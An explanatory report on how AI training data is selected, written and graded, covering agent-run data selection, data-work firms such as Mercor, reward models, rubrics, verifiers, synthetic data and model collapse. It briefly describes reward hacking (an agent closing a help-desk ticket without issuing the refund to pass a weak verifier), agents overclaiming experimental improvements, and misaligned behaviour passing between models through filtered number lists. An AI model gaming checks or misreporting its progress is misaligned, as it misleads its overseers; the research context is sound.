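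nanochat uses only about the first 2 percent of ClimbMix. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could pick a better 2 percent. Each selection rule had to choose 14.4 million documents from a pool of 553 million.

The team ran one search to minimise bits per byte, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on ClimbMix documents they had set aside. They ran a separate search to maximise CORE, the average score on the 22 tasks from the DCLM project.

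For every document, the agents could use its length, the variety of its wording, its topic and format, and how well a small language model could predict its text. For part of the pool, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had also counted factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid steps. In a trial on that part, these counts helped slightly more than the cheaper features above. But a search using only length and variety of wording did as well as one using all the features.

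The best rule for predicting text works as follows:

1. It fills a third of the selection with random documents.
2. For the rest, it draws random documents in groups of three and keeps one from each group.
3. It gives a document a higher score for varied wording, predictable text, and a typical length and number of characters per token. Predictability counts for more when the wording is varied, because repetitive boilerplate is predictable too.
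4. It subtracts part of the average score for the document's topic and format, so that a few categories don't crowd out the rest.
5. It adds a random number to each score and keeps the document with the highest total.

The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which gives a document with score *s*₁ the following chance of beating rivals with scores *s*₂ and *s*₃:

e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + e^*s*₃)

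If a document scores one point higher than two others that are tied, its chance of being chosen is 2.718 / 4.718, or 58 percent, compared with 33 percent if all three were equally likely. The rule therefore favours higher-scoring documents but can still choose the others.

The agents, running GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 1,200 candidate rules. The team trained four small models for each rule to reduce the effect of chance. Each model took about ten minutes to train on an H100 chip, for a total of about 800 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $1,600, not counting the cost of running the agents and calculating the features. The FineWeb team used a hundred times as many chip-hours, though on larger models.

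The team then used the two best rules to train models of five sizes. The table shows each model's bits per byte, where lower is better. RegMix is a human-designed method that uses small trials to choose the proportion of each topic in the training data.

| Selection | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| DCLM quality classifier | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |
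| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| AutoData, searched for prediction | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
| AutoData, searched for CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |

Both of the agents' rules beat the human-designed methods at every model size. Random choice did too, and its results were close to the agents'. At 125 million parameters, the size used in the search, the best rule improved on random choice by 0.1 percent. At 1.3 billion, random choice was slightly better than either rule. Meng and colleagues describe AutoData as the best method at the four smaller sizes, but they count the better of its two rules at each size, and neither rule alone beat random choice at all four.

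The agents' better rule scored 0.273 on CORE at the largest model size, compared with 0.261 for random choice. The results varied so much between training runs that this difference was not statistically significant. Random choice had the highest CORE score at 537 million parameters.

One reason for these results is that Nvidia had already curated the corpus, so a second quality filter has less to remove and can make the text less varied. The prediction test also favours random choice, because a random sample of ClimbMix closely resembles the ClimbMix documents in the test. A rule that selects heavily for certain kinds of document makes the training text less like the test, which may be why the successful rules stayed close to random choice. The best rule for CORE selects half of its documents at random, and the best one from Gemini 3 Pro selects 85 percent at random. The prediction test does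 not fully explain the results, however, since the DCLM classifier also did worse than random choice on CORE at four of the five sizes.

AutoData therefore shows that an agent can cheaply find a filtering rule that doesn't harm a good corpus, whereas older filters did harm it. It doesn't show that agents build better corpora than people do. Testing that would require giving an agent raw web text and comparing the corpus it builds with one such as ClimbMix.

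### From small models to large ones

AutoData's small models each trained on 0.42 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's main run used about 13,000 times as many. Testing 1,200 rules at full size would take too much compute, so an agent's search is useful only if the rules that help small models also help large ones.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, with sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the largest. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Extrapolating from several sizes with a fitted curve was no more accurate for the same amount of computing.

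Small models predicted the results on school science questions well, but on some other tests their predictions were little better than guessing. Measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, improved the predictions, because that probability can rise before the model gets any more questions right.

An 80 percent success rate is good enough to reject a bad corpus. Choosing between an agent's best candidates is probably harder, because they tend to be similar in quality. In *DataDecide*, retraining a 1-billion-parameter model on the same corpus could shift its accuracy on a test by around 2 percentage points.

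Training settings can also make comparisons between small models misleading. To keep comparisons fair, researchers normally train every small model with the same settings, but before a large run they tune the settings to the chosen data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing data and found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, could reverse a result. At one common learning rate, a small model trained on the DCLM corpus did better than one trained on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text, but at a slightly higher rate it did worse.

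Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the change in the model's error on the test text is roughly

−η*a* + ½η²*c*

Here *a* measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction the test text requires, and *c* measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 1.0 and *c* = 8, and dataset B has *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it reduces the error by 0.0096, compared with 0.0089 for B. At 0.1, B looks better, with a reduction of 0.08 compared with 0.06 for A.

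Their remedy is to train the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. At standard rates, the small models' ranking of the 23 datasets correlated below 0.75 with the ranking from a larger, individually tuned model. At low rates, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. AutoData kept the training settings of its small models fixed, so its rules may partly reflect those settings.

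Other studies also find that data chosen with small models can help larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), such data helped a 760-million-parameter model much more than random data did. The benefit held as the smaller model was shrunk, until it used a quarter of the larger model's computing. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) reports that a data mix found with a 350-million-parameter model also beat the alternatives at 1 billion. These gains were much larger than AutoData's. For example, at 350 million parameters, Nvidia's mix raised average accuracy to 54.8 percent, from 52.2 percent with random proportions.

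A laboratory can reduce the risk by using small models to pick a few candidates and then testing those on a larger model. This takes more computing power and gives an agent fewer results to learn from. The public evidence also comes only from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The large models in these studies had at most about 1 billion parameters, and those in the DCLM comparison had 7 billion.

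## How people write and grade training data

A selection rule can only filter existing examples. The web contains few complete records of someone closing a company's accounts or working through a difficult legal question, so AI developers pay people to produce such examples and to judge what models write. Most of these data workers get their jobs through specialised firms, and many never learn which developer uses their work.

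### Labelling items and writing answers

Labelling is the simplest job. A worker receives an item and written guidelines, then picks a category or marks a position. On one project for Meta, thousands of contractors at the data firm Mercor tagged what appeared in Instagram videos. A former online tutor, whose employer had switched to a chatbot, listened to minute-long recordings of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped talking.

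Because workers make mistakes, a firm can send the same item to several of them and keep the label most of them chose. If three workers are each right 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). The gain is smaller when an unclear guideline misleads all three in the same way.

Other workers write complete answers for a model to imitate. For example, Palazzolo reports in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI asked scores of biologists with doctorates to summarize the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for simultaneously measuring the effects of many variants on gene expression. Some workers also write down every step of their reasoning so that the model can learn it along with the answer.

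Some projects accept only requests that current models get wrong, which workers call "stumpers". These take time to find because the models' weak points are hard to guess. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may still produce a train route with a change at a station where the two lines don't meet.

### Comparing two answers

Judging answers is usually quicker than writing them. The worker sees a request with two answers from a model and picks the better one. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a company profile published by the investment firm Contrary, gives the example of physicians who rank competing diagnoses by the quality of the clinical reasoning behind them.

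No developer could ask a physician to judge every answer that a model writes during training. Instead, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. It reads a request and an answer and returns a number *r*. A standard formula turns the numbers for two answers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the logistic function of *r*(A) − *r*(B). Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

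Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a worker prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 percent. The training program compares this prediction with the worker's actual choice. Its measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

- If the worker picked A, the error is −ln 0.731 = 0.31.
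- If the worker picked B, the error is −ln 0.269 = 1.31.

The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the error. The adjustment widens the gap between the two scores a little if the grader chose A, but narrows it by more if the grader chose B, because the model had scored A higher.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions. It also gives predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. If A scores one point more than B, and B scores one point more than C, then A scores two points more than C, and the probability of preferring A to C is 88 percent.

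Reinforcement learning software can then use the scores to train the main model. The method assumes that a single number can describe how good an answer is, which is less accurate when people's tastes differ. If half the workers like short answers and the other half like long ones, the reward model may score both kinds about equally, which matches neither group's preference. The main model may also learn to produce whatever raises the score, such as a confident tone, without giving better answers.

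### Writing a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, with points for each, that a specialist writes for a particular task. Another person or a language model can then use it to grade any number of answers. Unlike a comparison, which only identifies the better answer, a rubric records what was good about an answer.

Suppose the task is to write a memo for a tenant who wants to sublet an office. The rubric might look like this:

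| Criterion | Points available | One model's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the clause of the lease on subletting | 4 | 4 |
| Explains when the landlord may refuse | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the notice period | 3 | 3 |
| Cites a clause that does not exist | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

The specialist could add a condition that a memo scores nothing unless it states whether the tenant may sublet. Mercor uses such a condition in ACE, its test of how well models help consumers with tasks such as shopping. ACE also deducts points for claims that a model's web sources don't support. About 100 specialists helped develop 200 tasks for the first version of APEX, a test of professional work in law, medicine, consulting and investment banking. Kim reports that each task would take a professional one to eight hours and has an average of 29 grading criteria.

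Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning for work that a program cannot mark as right or wrong. But a rubric covers only the criteria its writer thought of, so a memo can meet all of them and still give bad advice.

### Building an environment and its verifier

For agents, people have to build a place to work as well as a way to grade the result. Kim describes a simulated help desk for training a customer service agent. The work on such an environment might go as follows:

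1. Engineers build a working copy of the help-desk software.
2. Writers fill it with customer histories, support articles and rules for passing on difficult cases.
3. A specialist writes a task and works out the correct result.
4. An engineer writes the verifier, which inspects the system after the agent has finished.
5. The team runs several models on the task and reads their attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the task is of little use, because the training program learns from differences between scores.

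Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $45 order and company policy allows it. A good verifier checks the simulated database for exactly one refund of $45 on the right order, a closed ticket, and no other changes. A verifier that checked only whether the ticket was closed would give full marks to an agent that closed it without issuing the refund, and training would make the agent more likely to do this again.

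Mercor has also asked groups of lawyers, consultants or bankers to act as a team in their own profession. They receive email accounts, calendars and a chat program, and produce at least 100 documents about an invented business problem, such as whether a mining company should enter the data-centre business. Another group then uses these documents to write tasks that current models fail, with rubrics and example answers. In July 2026 Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune. According to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on.

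### Checking the workers

A firm can measure a worker's accuracy by mixing in test items whose answers it already knows. Suppose a yes-or-no job includes ten such items, and the firm dismisses anyone who gets fewer than eight right. Someone who clicks at random has a 5 percent chance of passing, while someone who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance, so the firm also dismisses about one good worker in fourteen. With twenty test items and a pass mark of sixteen, random clickers pass 0.6 percent of the time and good workers 96 percent, but the firm pays for twice as many answers it already knows.

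Many items have no known answer, so firms also check how often workers agree with each other. The raw percentage can mislead because two people who both accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The table shows how two workers might judge the same 100 answers.

| | Worker 2 accepts | Worker 2 rejects | Total |
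|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Worker 1 rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each accepts 80 percent of the answers. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the workers cover:

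κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each worker had accepted only half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 80 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

A low kappa can come from a careless worker, a vague guideline, or a question on which competent people disagree, and someone has to read the disputed items to find out which. Two workers can also share a misconception, so a high kappa doesn't prove that their labels are right.

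Long answers and rubrics vary too much to check by counting how often workers agree, so firms pay other workers to review them. Firms also have to watch for workers who cheat by using chatbots. They forbid this because their customers are paying for human expertise, but workers under time pressure do it anyway. After one retail specialist's target fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they couldn't answer.

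Firms can't always be sure who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on Outlier, the platform through which the data company Scale AI hires workers. Buyers work under another person's name and qualifications.

### From cheap labelling to specialists

Early data work was mostly cheap and done in bulk, much of it by outsourcing firms in lower-income countries. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that one of them, Sama, had paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of underpayment and wage theft against outsourcing firms in the industry.

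Training on ordinary workers' ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Models improved faster at programming, where software could test their answers. To get similar feedback in other fields, developers began paying professionals to write down what a good result looks like. They also needed professionals because easy tasks had become less useful as models mastered them, and someone who doesn't know contract law can't tell which of two plausible contracts is better.

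Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard School students to teach a model to compose music (The Information) and that former investment bankers were training its models to do entry-level work on Wall Street (Bloomberg). Mercor's contractors earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Kim. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys a year later. A few people earn even more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates.

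Low-paid labelling also continues. The Instagram project at Mercor employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended it and invited the workers to do the same job on a new project for $16 an hour.

### The firms and their customers

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information, a technology news site. Handshake, a job site for college graduates, entered the business in 2025. The Information reported that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training (the current rate of sales extended over a year) rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion within about a year.

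The table lists the largest firms for which figures are available. The figures come from different years, so they give only a rough idea of the firms' relative size.

| Firm | People registered | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | More than 5 million | $614 million, first half of 2026 | Riley; The Information |
| Handshake | 18 million students and alumni on its job site | Nearly $1 billion annualised, 2026 | Kim; The Information |
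| Surge AI | About 1 million | $1.2 billion, 2024 | Kim |
| Scale AI | More than 700,000 | About $870 million, 2024 | The company; Kim |
| Turing | More than 3 million | About $300 million annualised, early 2025 | Kim |
| Invisible Technologies | Not given | $134 million, 2024 | Kim |
| Micro1 | Not given | $100 million annualised, December 2025 | Kim |

The revenue figures overstate what the firms keep. Mercor's revenue includes everything its customers pay, much of which goes to contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Contractors receive about two thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

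Headcounts are even less informative. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid" to train models. If five million people had equally shared two thirds of $614 million, or about $410 million, each would have earned $82 in six months. The number working at any time is much smaller. Kim puts Mercor's active contractors at just over 30,000 in October 2025, with total pay of more than $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that comes to roughly four hours a week each.

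Suppliers of training data have few customers. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, provided 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Its largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A supplier can sometimes infer a customer's plans from its orders. If a laboratory suddenly orders thousands of chemistry problems, for example, its next model is probably weak in chemistry.

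In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's own AI laboratory. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, then stopped working with Scale. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million by September, and SiliconANGLE suggests that customers leaving Scale may account for part of this. Scale sued Mercor that September, alleging that a former employee had downloaded confidential documents about Scale's customers before joining Mercor. Meta kept buying from Mercor even after investing in Scale.

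### Working conditions and lawsuits

Applicants to Mercor start with a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. Successful candidates then go through identity and background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement. Many also install software that records what they do on their computers, and Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Some workers say they turn the software off and work unpaid to stay within a task's time limit.

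The work comes and goes with the laboratories' experiments. A laboratory finds that its model is weak in a subject and orders data. When the first batch is ready, the work stops while the laboratory trains a model on it and looks at the results. It may then order more, ask for something slightly different, or end the project. The data firm wants workers ready for the next order but doesn't want to pay them in the meantime, so it hires more contractors than it needs.

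Longreads excerpts an essay by the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and waiting for work, but also notes that workers value the flexibility.

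The main legal dispute is over whether these workers are independent contractors or employees. In the United States, contractors generally have no right to overtime pay, paid breaks or unemployment benefits. Workers filed three class actions against Mercor within about six months in late 2025 and early 2026, arguing that the company controls their work so closely that they are employees. Workers had already brought similar cases against Surge and Scale, and Scale was settling. Heidi Hagberg, a spokesperson for Mercor, said the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

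The classification affects pay. The new rate of $16 an hour on the Instagram job was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor told workers that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could keep working at that rate if they wanted to.

On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier's tracking of workers and its biometric identity checks. Outlier has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses these practices and that workers agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

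### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in it that stole passwords and other credentials. Developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed the breach, described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, and said it had acted promptly to contain the damage (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

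The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists 939 gigabytes of source code among the data. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims.

Meta indefinitely stopped all its work with Mercor after a data breach, according to a Wired report reproduced in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and describes the laboratories' training methods as the most sensitive material at risk. The breach also exposed contractors, and a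 class action over it covers more than 40,000 people.

Another lawsuit alleges that Mercor broke federal rules by sharing applicants' background checks with partners, and that it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it would contest them, according to a press report republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

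Mercor kept growing after the breach, although Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by July. Foody says Mercor passed $2 billion in annualised revenue in June, which means it took in at least $167 million that month. That is 27 percent of its revenue for the first half of the year, compared with the 17 percent it would have been if sales had been steady.

### Whether the work runs out

People who train a model to do their job may expect not to be needed once it has learned, and for some this has already happened. One contractor with a master's degree in linguistics wrote rubrics steadily for a year. Late in 2025 he found it harder to come up with questions the model got wrong, even about obscure theories and little-known Indigenous languages. He went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at most, his colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. Five months later he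 was still out of work, and the job advertisements he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

The industry's revenue grew rapidly in the same period. Customers leaving Scale can explain only part of this, because Mercor and Handshake together had annualised revenue of about $3 billion in 2026, more than three times Scale's 2024 revenue. The linguist's experience is compatible with that growth if laboratories stop buying data on one subject and start buying it on another. The advertisements he saw fit this pattern, but they offer little to a linguist who isn't a doctor.

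Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work there is. A million dollars buys 62,500 hours of labelling at $16 an hour, but only 2,500 hours of a lawyer's time at $400. The industry could therefore take in more money while employing fewer people for fewer hours. None of the firms publishes its total hours worked, so it is hard to tell whether this is happening. Models can also write some of the labels and tasks.

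Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because each occupation has methods that models haven't learned and each company has its own rules. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* offers some support. It matched 29 AI benchmarks to a government list of 18,797 tasks in American jobs and found that the benchmarks covered 924 of them, about 5 percent. Only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. But models may be able to do tasks that no benchmark covers, and Mercor sells the data that would be used to cover them.

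Specialists are also hard to replace in building RL environments. Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading developers, makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Writing the tasks takes people skilled at attacking AI systems, and the company's chief executive, Peter McIntyre, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world". He warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in describing this expertise as scarce, but the shortage also limits how much his company can sell.

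Some researchers think training environments could replace part of the human feedback that developers now buy, because the environments score attempts automatically. People would then move from grading answers to building environments and making them harder as models improve.

Mercor expects AI laboratories to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries, according to 茄子's summary of its forecasts for investors. It has also begun to look for new laboratories as customers, including Chinese ones, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The investor forecasts also show its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying contractors and other direct costs, rising from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Direct costs would then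 fall from 67 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue. If contractors' pay fell in proportion, Mercor's revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same.

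## Models that produce and grade training data

AI developers already use models for much of the work they also pay data workers to do. A model can pick the better of two answers, write solutions for another model to imitate, or turn a web page into exercises, usually for far less than a person would charge. Agents can also attempt larger jobs, such as writing a task and its verifier, or planning a dataset and revising it after each training run.

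### Replacing a human rater

A model rater gets the same request, answers and guidelines as a human rater and picks the better answer. Models sometimes pick an answer only because it comes first, so careful developers repeat the comparison with the order swapped and count a changed verdict as a tie. Developers can then train a reward model on the verdicts, as they would on human choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper, made the method well known. In that work, a model picked the less harmful answers according to a list of written principles, while human workers still judged which answers were more helpful.

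Experts often disagree, which limits how closely any grader can match them. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals compare pieces of work from their own fields, such as legal briefs and spreadsheets. An automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time, and two professionals agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. In *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 decided whether medical answers met criteria that physicians had written. In five of seven subject areas, it matched physicians' decisions better than the average physician did.

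Models can grade better when they are trained for the task. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which a model trained to grade coding agents agreed with people more than 90 percent of the time. A general-purpose model given only instructions did not reach that rate.

Models seem to be much worse at judging their own progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares agents' conclusions about their experiments with the logged results. In 310 experiments on training a small language model faster, only 16 percent of the changes that agents took for improvements had beaten the best result so far. Agents built later experiments on 91 percent of these supposed improvements. In a chip-design test, 29 percent of the supposed improvements were real, but 20 percent of the changes agents had dismissed were also real improvements.

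Agreement rates also don't show whether a grader keeps repeating the same mistake. A majority vote among human raters removes some of their mistakes, but a single model tends to make the same mistake on every similar item. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior the model wrongly rewards.

Luo and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in their model judge, which was supposed to reject tasks that merely copied an existing one with new names. It accepted some whose instructions differed from the original only by ten swapped nouns, on the grounds that a solver would have to work out something materially different. Of eight such tasks the team measured, six shared between 74 and 94 percent of their words, in order, with the original. The team then wrote a program to compare the texts word by word and had the judge reject any task whose only differences were changed names.

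Developers can save money by using a model judge only on doubtful cases. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a search for leaked test questions that first uses cheaper signals to shortlist training examples that resemble a question. A model then classifies each example as a copy, a paraphrase or merely similar in style. It rated about 3 percent of the question-example pairs it examined as severe contamination.

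### Filtering answers with a verifier

When software can check an answer, a model can produce its own training examples. The model writes many solutions to each problem, the software discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Developers call this rejection sampling. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, collected about 600,000 reasoning examples this way for its R1 model in early 2025.

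The method works even when the model usually fails. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct solution in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.1, sixteen attempts produce at least one correct solution 81 percent of the time.

But hard problems also make small errors in the verifier more harmful. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. It lets through 45 wrong solutions, so 31 percent of the training data is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 solutions are correct, the verifier accepts about 50 wrong ones, which make up 83 percent of the data. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore leave mostly wrong solutions in a dataset of hard ones. It may also accept solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

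### Rewriting documents

A model can also rewrite a real document, for example as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. The facts come from the document, so the model doesn't have to know them already.

Developers can reuse good text more often by having a model rewrite it. A model learns less each time it trains on the same page, but new wording seems to restore some of the benefit. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this for *Kimi K2* (2025). A model trained ten times on the same texts answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9 percent correctly. Moonshot also checked the rewrites against the originals, because a model can change a fact while rewriting without anyone noticing.

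*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Using a rewriting model with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably improve results, so this kind of data production does not require the most capable models.

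### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next, a degradation called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) tested this by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, having it write a replacement dataset, training the next model on that dataset, and repeating the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

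One cause is that rare material disappears. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents, the chance that none mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. In that case, the next model would have no material on the disease to learn from, and neither would any later one.

Errors also add up from one model to the next. For example, a model might only estimate people's average height. It learns from a batch of real measurements, and its estimate has an error with variance *v* (the average squared error). It then generates a batch of the same size for the next model, whose estimate includes the old error plus a new one of the same typical size. If each batch replaces the previous one, the variance after *n* generations is *nv*.

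The result is very different if developers keep the real data and every later batch. The *n*th model then averages *n* batches, and the newest batch has a weight of only 1/*n*. If that batch's error is *e*ₙ, the new estimate is

estimateₙ = estimateₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ/*n*

The variance is therefore

*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten generations this is 1.55*v*, and it never exceeds 1.65*v*. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression and saw the same pattern in small language models. The models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old in every generation, but not when the data accumulated. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor degradation when they kept 10 percent of the original text.

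So mixing in real data can prevent runaway collapse, and no developer has to train a model only on its predecessor's output. But synthetic data still isn't as good as real data. Ten batches of real measurements would have reduced the variance to 0.1*v*, whereas one real batch and nine generated ones leave it at 1.55*v*. The generated batches contain no new information about people's height. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the related theoretical point that even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

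Generated data can still be useful if something outside the model adds information, such as a verifier that rejects wrong answers or a document that supplies facts. The results in *Demystifying Synthetic Data* fit this explanation. Models trained on rewritten web pages showed no sign of collapse, while models trained on mixtures containing textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch showed some of the patterns the theory predicts.

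### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the responses that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

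The effect also extended to harmful behavior. The team trained another model to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers on other subjects, and then had it produce lists of numbers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from a normal model.

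The trait generally passed only between models with the same starting parameters, and a simplified calculation explains why. Suppose the first model, the teacher, differs from the student by a small change Δ in its parameters. Let *J* be a table of how much each parameter affects the model's output on number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce this difference, its parameters change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate and *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply this change by Δ, parameter by parameter, and add up the results:

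Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|²

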